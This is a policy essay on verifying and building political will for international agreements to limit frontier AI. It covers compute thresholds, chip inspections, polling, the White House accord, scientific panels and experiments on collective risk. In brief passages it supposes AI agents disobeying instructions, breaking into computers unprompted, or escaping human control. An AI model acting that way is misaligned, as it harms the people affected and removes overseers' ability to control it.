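Better training methods also make any fixed limit less effective over time. Suppose that each year developers can get the same result with a third of the computing. The run that needed 29,000 chips would need about 9,600 chips and 13.5 megawatts after one year, and about 3,200 chips and 4.5 megawatts after two. After about 15 months, its power use would fall below 10 megawatts, the least that satellites can reliably detect.

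Governments could leave the limit at 10²⁶ operations, but two years later it would allow models that would originally have taken 9 × 10²⁶. Or they could keep the level of danger constant by cutting the limit by two thirds every year. After four years the limit would be about 1.2 × 10²⁴, close to the one in the strictest draft, and inspectors would have to look for sites with a few hundred chips.

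Small data centres far outnumber large ones. A 2023 estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite put the worldwide total at between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A check that flagged 2 percent of compliant sites would raise about 20 false alarms among 1,000 large data centres and 400 among 20,000 smaller ones.

A limit on computing power is therefore most useful for a few years, or as a trigger for closer examination if governments revise it often. To last longer, an agreement might also have to restrict research into better methods. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check such restrictions, including search warrants and reviews of training code, but warns that some are not ready and others may prove undesirable. Research is also harder to observe than a large data centre, and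 many people would not want a government to have the power to search for forbidden ideas.

If governments kept a register of every new chip, they would need to search for hidden ones only when the agreement began. Each year without a register adds more chips to find later, which is a reason to start one before states agree on any limits.

### Checking what known data centres do

Inspectors could visit data centres to count chips and install cameras, then return to check whether any chips were missing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates this method as usable now, with strong precedents in nuclear inspections, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The inspections also would not show what the chips were used for between visits.

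*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a way to answer that question by accounting for each chip's time. Over 100 days, a data centre with 30,000 chips has 3 million chip-days. If inspectors confirm that permitted work took up 2.5 million of them, the remaining 500,000 could supply about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly a sixth of what the forbidden run would need. The total unexplained chip-time across all of a country's data centres has to be small, because developers can increasingly spread one training run over several sites.

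The hard part is confirming that the work done is permitted. Inspectors could rerun a sample of it and compare the results, but they would need a data centre that both governments trusted not to leak secrets, and no such data centre exists.

Features built into chips could eventually keep a more complete record, for example by reporting a chip's approximate location or logging the programs it runs. Some chips already have security features that these could build on. Baker and colleagues think built-in features would give the clearest view of how chips are used. However, the designs still have unsolved security problems, and countries might need to replace less secure chips.

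Separate devices attached to existing chips would avoid some of that expense. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that one version could be ready for testing within two years, though they expected most verification methods to take years of research. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data entering and leaving a data centre. This record could help inspectors check whether computing was used as declared, but it cannot reveal undeclared data centres.

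The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) handles these gaps more bluntly, by requiring owners to switch off their chips if inspectors cannot tell whether the chips are doing forbidden work. Inspectors would then keep checking that the chips stay off. That is much easier than verifying what running chips are doing, but it would be expensive for a country that had bought the chips for ordinary business. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the draft would monitor groups of as few as 16 H100 chips.

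### Tests, incidents and people

Other governments learn little from a safety test unless they know that the developer tested the same model it uses. Scher and Thiergart suggest running tests in a protected part of a chip, where only code approved by both sides can run. Governments could then confirm that the tested model matches the one in use, but today's chips may not be secure enough to withstand attacks by a determined government. The tests are also immature, so even a genuine result can miss a dangerous ability.

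Government institutes in Britain and the United States already test some models with the developers' consent. President Trump's September accord with technology companies also covers internal and external reviews, according to *白宫与美AI巨头签协议 涉及内外部审查* (王 and 胡, 2026), a report for China's state news agency. But the Chinese government may not accept an evaluator that the US government accepts, especially if a company chooses the evaluator and decides how much access to give.

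Incident reports are harder to check. Other governments can investigate an incident that a country reports, but they may never learn about one that it conceals. They are more likely to find out if the harm reaches their own computers, because they can then compare the damage with what the other country told them.

Inspectors would also find it hard to check whether companies protect their models from theft, since examining a company's security rules does not show whether its staff follow them. But countries have little reason to cheat on this duty, because they do not want their own models stolen.

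Employees can reveal things that chips and cameras cannot. Baker and colleagues say that programmes to protect and reward whistleblowers need no new technology and could cover every part of an agreement. California adopted a law in 2025 that protects some employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks, but protection that works across borders is still a proposal. Such protection would matter most in countries where reporting a violation could lead to prison.

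The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how long people can keep a secret. The 1972 convention banning these weapons had no inspections. The Soviet Union joined it, then ran a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments learned its scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. A whistleblower can expose a violation that every technical check has missed, but other countries cannot count on one coming forward in time.

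### Inspection and secrecy

Inspectors who can see enough to recognise a forbidden training run may also learn how a company builds its models. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that the access that would expose cheating often also reveals weaknesses a rival could exploit, and that this is a main reason arms control is rare. Hatz describes a similar problem in American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China, where sharing more complex technology required more trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

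Governments have sometimes solved this by narrowing what inspectors can see. Under the 1987 missile treaty, American inspectors spent years at the gates of a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk. They could examine large containers that came out but could not wander around the factory. Recording the data that enter and leave a data centre follows the same idea, though data are harder to interpret than a missile in a container.

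Some AI researchers hope to go further, with devices that confirm a rule has been kept without showing anyone the model or its training data. To trust such a device, both governments would have to examine its design and know who made it. Baker and colleagues also warn that verification could concentrate information and power, and recommend limiting it to very large uses of computing.

Researchers from the United States, China and Europe wrote *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* together (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). They want governments to turn broad aims into specific claims that others can check, and say that finding methods acceptable to both the United States and China will take more research and testing. Their collaboration is encouraging, but neither government has to accept their advice.

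### How much checking is enough

In the earlier game where exploiting the other country's restraint yields 4, a one-in-three chance of being caught in time is enough to deter cheating. Two independent checks that each catch 20 percent of violations would together catch 36 percent, which is just enough.

But a country may expect a much larger gain from breaking an AI agreement. If exploitation yields 10 and the other payoffs stay the same, the chance of detection has to be at least 78 percent. Six independent checks that each catch 20 percent of violations would together catch only 74 percent. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification and think each could become much stronger than a 20 percent check, but most of the technical layers are not ready.

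Partial checks therefore suit an agreement to test models or report incidents better than a long halt to frontier development. Scher and Thiergart are more optimistic and believe many agreements could be verified soon if governments allowed enough physical access. That may be true of declared data centres, but even generous access to them would not rule out hidden ones.

Some promises are useful with hardly any verification, because both sides want to keep them. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, in The Straits Times, reports that the two leaders agreed in Shenzhen in November that humans should be involved in any major military action. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced no way to check this. Each leader has his own reasons not to let a machine start a war, but outsiders would find it very hard to tell whether either army was keeping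 the promise.

The emergency channel for AI incidents also needs little checking, because it mainly requires officials to agree on whom to contact and when. In mid-November it was still not operational, and the two governments relied largely on direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

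## What is political will, and what creates it?

Governments need ways to check compliance with an AI agreement only if they want an agreement. When governments fail to reach one, campaigners and officials often blame a lack of political will, usually without saying who was unwilling to do what.

Post, Raile and Raile (2010), in *Defining Political Will*, tried to make the term precise enough to analyse. By their definition, a policy has political will behind it when:

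- its supporters have enough power between them to adopt it and carry it out;
- they agree on what the problem is, and the problem is on the government's agenda;
- they are committed to their position;
- they support the same general solution, and it has a real chance of working.

Political will is always for a particular policy at a particular time. It usually belongs to a group, except in a dictatorship, where it is practically the ruler's intention. *Understanding ‘Political Will’*, a paper on development policy, defines it more narrowly as one person's determination to do and say what will bring about a result. This definition is easier to apply to a president, but it explains less, because a US president who is determined to have a treaty still needs the Senate to approve it.

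### Does the term explain anything?

Linn Hammergren, who studied judicial reform, complained in 1998 that political will is "never defined except by its absence". Saying that climate talks failed because governments lacked political will is circular if the only evidence is that the talks failed. Pedley (2024), in *Understanding change as politics not political will*, a guide for aid officials, adds that the phrase can hide a collective action problem, for instance among ministers who all want the same reform.

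Political will is best assessed by looking for each of its parts separately, before the outcome is known. Funding is one sign. Post and colleagues note that governments often set up anti-corruption bodies and then deny them the funds or powers they need. A law is a stronger sign if it has penalties and somebody to enforce them. Politicians also show commitment when they take a political risk, for instance by opposing their own donors or making a public promise that would embarrass them if they broke it.

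Another test of political will is whether a policy survives a change of government. Australia introduced a carbon price in July 2012, and a new government repealed it two years later. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 survived changes of governing party in 2010 and 2024, although the Conservatives promised in 2025 to repeal it. Political will that lasts one term can be enough to pass a law, but a rival country needs to expect it to last longer before giving up an AI programme in return.

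Post and colleagues also describe ways to fake commitment, such as studying a problem endlessly, firing an official, or agreeing on a compromise that everyone knows will not work. Their definition includes the capacity to carry out a policy and the policy's chance of working, so it comes close to listing everything that success requires and is partly circular again. They accept that people may dispute both inclusions. The definition is still useful for identifying which part is missing before the outcome is known.

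Sometimes political will can depend on a procedure. In the 1980s the US Congress broadly agreed that the country had too many military bases, but members blocked closures in their own districts. Congress then had a commission draw up a single list, which the president and Congress could accept or reject only as a whole. This led to base closures even though members were no more willing than before to lose their own bases.

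### Public opinion on climate action

The Developmental Leadership Program's *Where does political will come from* traces political will to motivated people who form coalitions and win arguments over ideas. Disasters can also create it. In democracies, it depends largely on whether politicians expect voters to reward them for acting.

Voters seem willing to support action on climate change. In 2021 and 2022, interviewers for the Gallup World Poll asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1 percent of their household income every month to fight global warming. After weighting for population, 69 percent said yes, and 89 percent wanted their government to do more. Respondents also guessed how many out of 100 people in their country would give the 1 percent. The average guess was 43 overall, and each country's average was too low.

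The question was hypothetical and did not mention a particular tax or policy, so some people may have said yes because it sounded right. But in a separate American sample of about 2,000 people, those who said yes gave 43 percent more real money to a climate charity. Willingness was lower in the richest fifth of countries, where contributions would raise the most money, at 62 percent compared with 78 percent in the poorest fifth.

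The low guesses matter because many people contribute only if they expect others to. Each extra percentage point in a person's guess was associated with a 0.46-point higher chance that they would contribute. If the guess caused the willingness, correcting the 26-point error would raise willingness by about 12 points, to 81 percent. But willingness could also affect the guess, since people who are willing to pay may assume that others are too.

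Public support also explains little about which governments act. Countries where more people thought their fellow citizens should fight global warming tended to have passed more climate laws, but the correlation was only 0.20, which means support accounted for about 4 percent of the variation in the number of laws. One reason may be that support was high nearly everywhere, so it varied too little to explain why some governments did more than others.

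### American opinion on AI

The closest match to a treaty question comes from *On Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation. It reports that 77 percent of 2,509 American adults surveyed in February wanted their country to work with others to "create an international treaty to regulate large-scale AI programs". Support was 82 percent among Democrats and 78 percent among Republicans. The respondents came from opt-in online panels. The programme also informs people about proposals before asking for their view, so the result may be closer to what voters would think after some reflection than to what they think now. The question also left out what the United States would have to give up.

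Three polls in September asked people to choose between speed and safety, or between rivalry and cooperation. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. 최's *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선"…트럼프 '자율 규제'와 온도 차* gives that poll's sample size, and El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* gives the answers on speed. The Reuters/Ipsos figures come from The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The Nuclear Threat Initiative and ReThink Media commissioned the third poll from YouGov shortly before President Trump met President Xi.

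| Poll | Sample | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | 1,202 adults | Pause powerful AI until its safety can be assessed, slow it for the same reason, keep the current pace, or speed up | 30, 47, 14 and 5 percent |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 1,277 adults | Slowing AI development would be good or bad | 55 percent good, 13 percent bad |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 1,277 adults | Developing AI safely matters more, or staying ahead of the world does | 73 and 23 percent |
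| YouGov | 1,000 registered voters | Work with China to reduce AI risks, or win the AI race as soon as possible | 85 percent chose working with China |

Quinnipiac found 77 percent in favour of slowing or pausing, and Reuters/Ipsos found 55 percent in favour of slowing. About a third of the Reuters/Ipsos sample was unsure or did not answer, compared with about 4 percent of Quinnipiac's. Many people therefore probably lean towards slowing without holding a firm view.

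CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a survey of 2,051 adults, reports that most Americans want AI development to slow down but also think the United States must develop AI faster than China. Both are possible if China slows down too, or if the American lead is large enough to survive a slowdown. An agreement with China could satisfy these voters, but if China refused, nobody knows which goal they would give up.

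The wording of a poll question affects the size of the majority for AI oversight more than whether there is a majority. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* tested eight ways of asking about federal oversight and found support ranging from 59 to 78 percent. The institute campaigns for regulation, but its lowest figure is useful because it helps that cause least. Support also extends to drastic proposals. Data for Progress, a progressive firm, polled more than 1,300 likely voters and found 68 percent in favour of a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI development until a new regulator had set rules, and ban superintelligence permanently. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, 63 percent of Republicans supported the bill.

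All these polls are American, so they don't measure opinion in China. Even in the United States, majority support in a poll does not guarantee a decision. Raile, Raile and colleagues (2014), in *Defining Public Will*, warn against treating majority opinion as public will, which also requires the resolve to keep acting together. Their case study was gun control. In 2013 about nine in ten Americans supported background checks for all gun buyers, but a bill to extend the checks failed in the Senate with 54 of the 60 votes it needed. Opponents of gun control were fewer, but more of them decided their vote on that issue.

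AI may have the same problem. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that 64 percent of Americans think AI is developing too fast, but few think either party would handle it better. Voters who want slower development therefore have no obvious party to reward.

### Who would fight for AI safety?

A policy is more likely to last if some people make their living from it. The US Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 gave tax credits for clean energy, and much of the investment went to districts represented by Republicans, none of whom had voted for the law. In August 2024, 18 House Republicans asked their leaders not to repeal all the credits. In 2025, Congress still voted to end the wind and solar credits early, but it kept those for batteries and nuclear power for longer. The industry saved part of the policy after the government changed, and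 climate campaigners alone would probably have saved less.

AI safety has no industry of comparable size behind it. Firms that test or audit models would earn more under strict rules, and insurers and computer security companies might too, but AI developers are far richer. Developers and their investors also disagree about regulation. Leading the Future, a political fund with backers from OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who oppose strict AI rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports regulation. Anthropic is an unusual ally for campaigners because it sells the technology they want to restrain. Many people are suspicious of the industry's help with regulation. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that 43 percent of 1,690 adults thought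 rules drafted by the industry would mainly benefit the companies, while 9 percent thought they would mainly protect the public.

Workers, and people who live near data centres, are larger groups with something definite to lose. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 41 percent of employed Americans were worried about losing their job or working hours to AI. Quinnipiac found that 72 percent of respondents opposed a new data centre in their area, up from 65 percent in March. These groups can stop a building project or win limits on AI in a labour contract, as Hollywood's writers did after their strike in 2023. But a union may be satisfied once its members' jobs are safe, and a town once the data centre goes elsewhere, even though neither result makes a frontier model easier to control.

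The benefits of preventing an AI catastrophe would go to everyone, which makes the beneficiaries hard to organise. Pedley describes the same difficulty with property tax reform in Sierra Leone, where many citizens stood to gain a little and a few powerful owners stood to lose. Reform stalled in the city of Makeni because the council would not confront the owners. Leaders in Bo built support that had not existed when they started by setting clear rules, letting people appeal, and explaining on the radio every week what the taxes paid for.

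### Leadership from smaller countries

Governments without frontier developers have led much of the recent AI diplomacy, including the Finnish-Norwegian call and the Bridgetown summit. According to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*, 17 states and 10 AI developers have endorsed France's Paris Call for AI Security. The Brussels Times reports that Guterres wants UN members to establish the framework discussed in Bridgetown by next year. His envoy Amandeep Singh Gill has said it would be a structure that countries could use to build their own safety institutions, not a treaty or a regulation.

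Small countries have changed the climate agenda in the same way. Vanuatu led a campaign that got the UN General Assembly to ask the International Court of Justice what legal duties states have on climate change. In July 2025 the court answered that states have a legal duty to protect the climate. This gave campaigners and poorer countries a stronger argument, but it did not force any large emitter to cut emissions.

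Smaller countries can therefore help with two parts of political will, putting a problem on the agenda and drafting a solution, but they cannot replace the missing decision makers. The United States sent a senior diplomat to Bridgetown, and organisers expected Chinese experts, but the summit had no text for either government to negotiate.

### Company heads and the White House

Some of the strongest demands for restraint in 2026 came from inside the industry. Employees of AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier* in July. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying the company and OpenAI cared more about winning the race than about protecting the public. Evan Hubinger, who still works on safety at Anthropic, called the risk from current models low but put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10 percent.

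Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating globally. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators without waiting for other companies, and that Altman, who heads OpenAI, promised to do the same. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down, and said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

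Evaluators can embarrass a company or delay a product, so letting them in is a real but modest sacrifice. Coordinating the pace of AI development would be a much larger one. It is a collective action problem, and a private deal between rivals to slow down together might break American competition law. Company heads who call for a slowdown may mean it and still keep racing until a government requires all of them to slow down.

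President Trump has refused to do that, arguing that slowing down would give China an advantage. Axios' *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (2026) reports his answer to demands for regulation. On 29 September, he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, according to NDTV Profit's *"Robust Internal Control"* (2026).

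Under Post and colleagues' definition, the accord is weak evidence of will to restrain AI because it has no penalties. It still gives companies some reason to comply, since breaking a promise made publicly at the White House may damage their reputations. But an auditor that a company chooses can report a problem and still have no power to stop the model's release.

Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch wants the EU and the United States to enforce existing law now. He told cash.ch that politicians are losing control of the companies rather than of the technology, and that the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions would soon end irresponsible behaviour. His proposal is a useful test of political commitment because enforcing existing law needs no treaty and no new majority. But it has limits as a safety policy. Hacking laws usually require intent, which prosecutors would struggle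 to prove if an AI agent broke into a computer without being told to. Liability also mostly applies after the damage is done, which is too late if the disaster is irreversible.

The table applies the definition to one particular policy, a binding agreement between the United States and China to limit frontier AI.

| Part of political will | What exists in late 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
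| Enough decision makers | 32 states support the Finnish-Norwegian call | The American president and two thirds of the Senate |
| Shared view of the problem | Both governments discuss AI risks | The United States fears losing its lead, and China fears being shut out |
| Commitment | Some companies will admit outside evaluators | Laws, money or penalties behind an international limit |
| A solution thought effective | Wide support for testing models before release | An agreed limit, and a way to check it that both governments trust |

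China's public requests for limits are weak evidence of commitment, because they cost little while the United States is certain to refuse.

### Refusal as a policy

Supporters of the American government would say that it has considered binding rules on AI and rejected them, though the table could make it look undecided or timid. In their view, a pause would mostly help China, early rules might restrict the wrong things, and companies can change voluntary controls faster than legislators can change a law.

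There is good evidence of political will behind this policy. The administration has made AI and new data centres central to its economic plans, as 최 notes, and the president has consistently defended rapid development. He has also accepted unpopularity on the issue, since 67 percent of Americans disapprove of how he handles AI, according to the Los Angeles Times. A critic who says he lacks political will is really objecting to his choice of policy. The same is true of many climate disputes, where governments that protect coal or oil producers are often quite determined.

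Pedley gives a similar example from Rwanda, where outsiders thought the government lacked the will to improve its schools. The government was putting its effort into changing the language of teaching from French to English, which it considered more important. In 2020, though, only 3 percent of the 33,460 teachers tested had intermediate or advanced English.

The American policy could be deliberate and still be mistaken, since it depends on predictions that China would exploit a pause and that companies will keep promises nobody can enforce. People who want a binding agreement are more likely to change the policy by challenging those predictions with evidence, for instance on how well an agreement could be verified, than by asking the president to show more will.

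## Can foresight bring agreement before a disaster?

Better evidence about a danger might change a government's mind about whether an agreement is worth having. Foresight is organised work to assess future risks and options early enough to act on them. It includes scientific assessments, scenarios and agreed warning signs. Some people think foresight can help governments reach an agreement on AI before a disaster. Others think governments have had plenty of warnings and will act only after something goes badly wrong.

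### Collingridge's dilemma

The technology policy researcher David Collingridge described a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980): a technology is easiest to change when people know least about its effects. Few people in 1900 could have foreseen what cars would do to cities. By the time planners understood the effects, millions of people lived in suburbs where they needed a car.

Suppose an early rule costs 10 whether or not the danger is real. A government that waits pays 40 for a late rule if the danger is real and nothing if it isn't. If p is the probability that the danger is real, waiting costs 40p on average, so the early rule is cheaper when p is above 25 percent. But an early rule may miss its target because nobody understands the technology yet. If half of early rules fail, and the government then also has to pay for the late rule if the danger is real, acting early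 costs 10 + 20p on average and is cheaper only when p is above 50 percent.

Collingridge recommended dealing with this problem by choosing technologies and policies that are easy to correct when they turn out to be wrong, rather than expecting better forecasts to solve it. By that standard, a developer keeps more options open by running a model on its own servers than by publishing the weights. But publishing the weights lets users keep sensitive data in their own country and prevents the developer from cutting off their access.

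The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" much like Collingridge's. Both parts of the dilemma are severe for AI. More than a billion people already use conversational AI every week. The best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19 percent in January 2025 to 88 percent in 2026, so a rule written for early 2025 models would soon have applied to very different ones.

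Some of the missing evidence already exists inside AI companies. The panel notes that government experts mostly see the test results companies choose to share. A law requiring disclosure would ease that part of the dilemma without anyone having to predict the future. The panel also recommends tracking how models behave after release, and considers the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable".

### How scientists advise governments

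The IPCC is the usual model for turning research into advice that many governments accept. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes how it works. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and the IPCC's bureau selects authors with a balance of expertise, regions, genders and disciplines. The authors form three working groups, which cover the physical science, the effects of warming and ways to limit it. They assess existing research, and reviewers comment on several drafts. Authors settle disagreements by discussion instead of voting. They express any remaining uncertainty in fixed terms, where "likely" means a probability of at least 66 percent and "very likely" at least 90 percent.

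Government delegates then go through the summary for policymakers line by line and approve it by consensus, while the scientists who wrote the full report check that the summary still matches it. A government finds it harder to dispute the science later if its own delegates accepted the wording. But delegates can also remove material that embarrasses them. In 2014 they removed charts grouping countries' emissions by income from one summary, although the charts stayed in the full report.

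Governments also take time to approve reports. The IPCC completed six assessments in its first 37 years, about one every six years. At several meetings in 2024 and 2025, governments could not agree on a timetable for the seventh. AI policymakers could not wait that long for each report.

Two international bodies now assess AI faster. One produces the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio has led since the Bletchley summit. The first full edition came out in January 2025, according to the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, and a second followed in February 2026, with two shorter updates in between. The first edition involved 96 experts, including advisers nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. The advisers comment on drafts, but the writers decide what the report says.

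The UN's scientific panel has a wider remit and more formal ties to governments. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets three-year terms for the panel's 40 members and calls for a yearly report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". No more than two members may have the same nationality or employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The resolution does not provide for governments to approve the panel's text.

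| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Climate science, effects and responses | Capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, except military AI |
| Speed | A full assessment about every six years | Roughly yearly, with shorter updates | Yearly, with briefs on particular subjects |
| Choice of experts | Governments and organisations nominate, the bureau selects | The chair leads the writers, governments nominate advisers | The Secretary-General recommends, the General Assembly appoints |
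| Government approval of the text | Line by line for the summary | None | None |

The panel published its preliminary report less than five months after the Assembly appointed its members. It expects to publish its first comprehensive report in 2027, according to a United Nations press release (2026). The preliminary report was finished quickly partly because diplomats did not have to approve its wording. Without that approval, governments can dismiss the findings more easily, as the United States may do after voting against the panel's appointment. However, line-by-line approval does not reliably prevent this. American delegates approved IPCC summaries for decades before President Trump ordered the government to leave the IPCC.

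The panel's independence depends on more than its members serving in a personal capacity. When the Assembly appointed them, Ukraine's delegate objected that the Russian nominee had links to a state-owned bank, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Britain urged the members to publish their rules for using evidence and handling disagreements. The panel relies on existing UN resources and voluntary donations, and the Assembly may reconsider the panel's mandate when it reviews the Global Digital Compact.

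In 2026 the two AI assessments reached similar conclusions. The Safety Report found that AI capabilities were still improving quickly but unevenly. It said several developers had added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons. The UN panel concluded that nobody has a reliable method for controlling highly autonomous systems, and that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will obey instructions. It also counted more than 40 types of AI governance instruments, from laws to company codes, and found that their effectiveness is rarely measured.

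This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two assessments overlap. Bengio leads one and co-chairs the other, and the UN panel cites the 2026 Safety Report as a source for the evidence dilemma. But the panel includes scientists from the United States, China and Russia, and its report represents a broad consensus among its members, though none has to endorse every point. This makes the concerns harder to dismiss as those of one country or school of thought.

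The panel also lists questions it can't answer yet, including how far AI raises the risk that somebody deliberately starts a pandemic and whether the time AI saves on particular tasks will make whole economies more productive. Bommasani, writing before the panel existed, thought AI policy had ways to gather evidence but none to form a scientific consensus. He wanted NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, to fill that gap. He acknowledged that the conference depends heavily on money from AI companies, which would make it a questionable judge of how governments should regulate them.

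Scientific assessment helped produce a climate treaty long before most voters had noticed any damage. The IPCC published its first report in 1990, and governments adopted the climate convention two years later, though emissions kept rising.

### When people know the danger

Economists and biologists have tested in experiments whether people cooperate once they know about a shared danger. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues divided students into groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could put nothing, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account reached €120, the players kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they lost that money with a probability they knew from the start.

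| Risk of losing savings if the group fails | Average payout if nobody gives | Payout if everyone gives €20 | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50 percent | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10 percent | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

At a 10 percent risk, players were better off on average keeping their money, so their failure was not short-sighted. The result at 90 percent is more worrying, because half of the groups failed even though every player knew that failure would probably cost them all their remaining money. The groups that failed had collected about €113 on average, which was most of the money needed to prevent the disaster.

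In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) studied how uncertainty affects cooperation to avoid a disaster. Groups of ten players could discuss targets and make pledges before contributing. When players knew the exact amount required, most groups collected it. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference. But when players knew only that the required amount lay within a wide range, cooperation collapsed.

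A simpler version of the game shows why. Ten players can each give up to €20, and each loses €30 if the group's total falls short of a threshold. If they know that the threshold is €150, each player's fair share is €15. A player who gives nothing while the others give their share saves €15 but loses €30, so everyone has a reason to give as long as the others do.

Now suppose the required amount could be anything from €100 to €200, with every value equally likely. Each extra euro lowers the chance of disaster by at most one percentage point, which is worth €0.30 to the player who gives it and €3 to the group. Each player therefore does best by giving nothing, although all would be better off if everyone gave the full €20 and removed the risk.

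Better science can solve this problem only if it narrows the range enough. In this example, giving an extra euro benefits the giver only when the range is narrower than €30. Even if scientists halved the range from €100 to €50, selfish players would still give nothing. Barrett and Dannenberg found a similar threshold in a 2014 experiment that compared ranges of different widths.

This is discouraging for AI, because nobody knows how capable a model would have to be to escape human control, and experts disagree about whether one ever will. More research could make the danger much clearer, but each government might still be better off racing.

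Later experiments suggest that pledges and the timing of benefits also matter. Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) ran a similar game with a 50 percent risk, and five of ten groups succeeded, compared with one of ten in the original. The rules differed slightly, so the success rate at a given risk is not fixed. When players could announce pledges, seven of ten groups succeeded. Pledges helped even more when some players started with more money than others, raising the number of successful groups from two to six. Jacquet, Hagel and colleagues (2013) varied when the benefit arrived. Most groups succeeded when they received their money the next day, but none did when the reward was trees planted to benefit future generations.

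These games can't predict how often states will cooperate. Most of the players were students with a few dozen euros at stake, and the experimenter told them the rules and the odds. Governments have to answer to voters and companies, some of which profit from the danger. But they also have tools that most of the players lacked, such as trade penalties, side payments and years in which to build trust. The games are better evidence that warnings aren't enough, because many groups failed even though there were no lobbyists and the danger was beyond dispute.

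### Do strong rules follow crises?

When the UN panel published its report, Guterres welcomed it with the words "the science is here" (UN News, *'The science is here'*, 2026). Wilkinson and colleagues at Chatham House blame the deadlock on rivalry and company power, and think more science will not break it. They expect rapid progress only after a crisis makes inaction worse than cooperation.

A crisis could help bring agreement. A sudden, visible disaster focuses attention and reveals harms that people had ignored. Officials or technical experts temporarily gain the authority to overcome opponents who would normally block a decision. The opportunity is brief, because people's attention shifts and established interest groups regain their influence.

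Chesterman's older examples are the League of Nations, which followed the First World War, the United Nations, which followed the Second, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which he traces to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. But governments founded the IAEA in 1957, 12 years after the bombings. If a crisis can come that long before an agreement, almost any agreement will have followed one, which makes the theory hard to disprove.

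Wilkinson and colleagues examine three crises in detail and discuss the Chernobyl nuclear accident more briefly. They chose the three for their different scales and types of response, and treat the third, COVID-19, as a failure, so the cases are useful for studying which crises lead to lasting rules. But they can't be used to test whether agreement needs a crisis, because every case begins with one. To test that, the researchers would have had to start with a list of strong agreements and count how many came without a disaster.

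| Crisis | What governments already had | What they agreed afterwards | Was it binding between states? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, 1986 | The IAEA and its guidelines on accidents | Conventions on notification and assistance, 1986, and on reactor safety, 1994 | Yes |
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Central banks and committees of regulators | Basel III bank rules and the Financial Stability Board | No, but many countries wrote the bank rules into national law |
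| WannaCry, 2017 | Voluntary UN norms for cyberspace, from 2015 | Very little | No |
| COVID-19 | The World Health Organization (WHO) and its health regulations | Amended regulations, 2024, and a Pandemic Agreement, 2025 | The regulations yes, except for states that rejected them. The agreement is not in force. |

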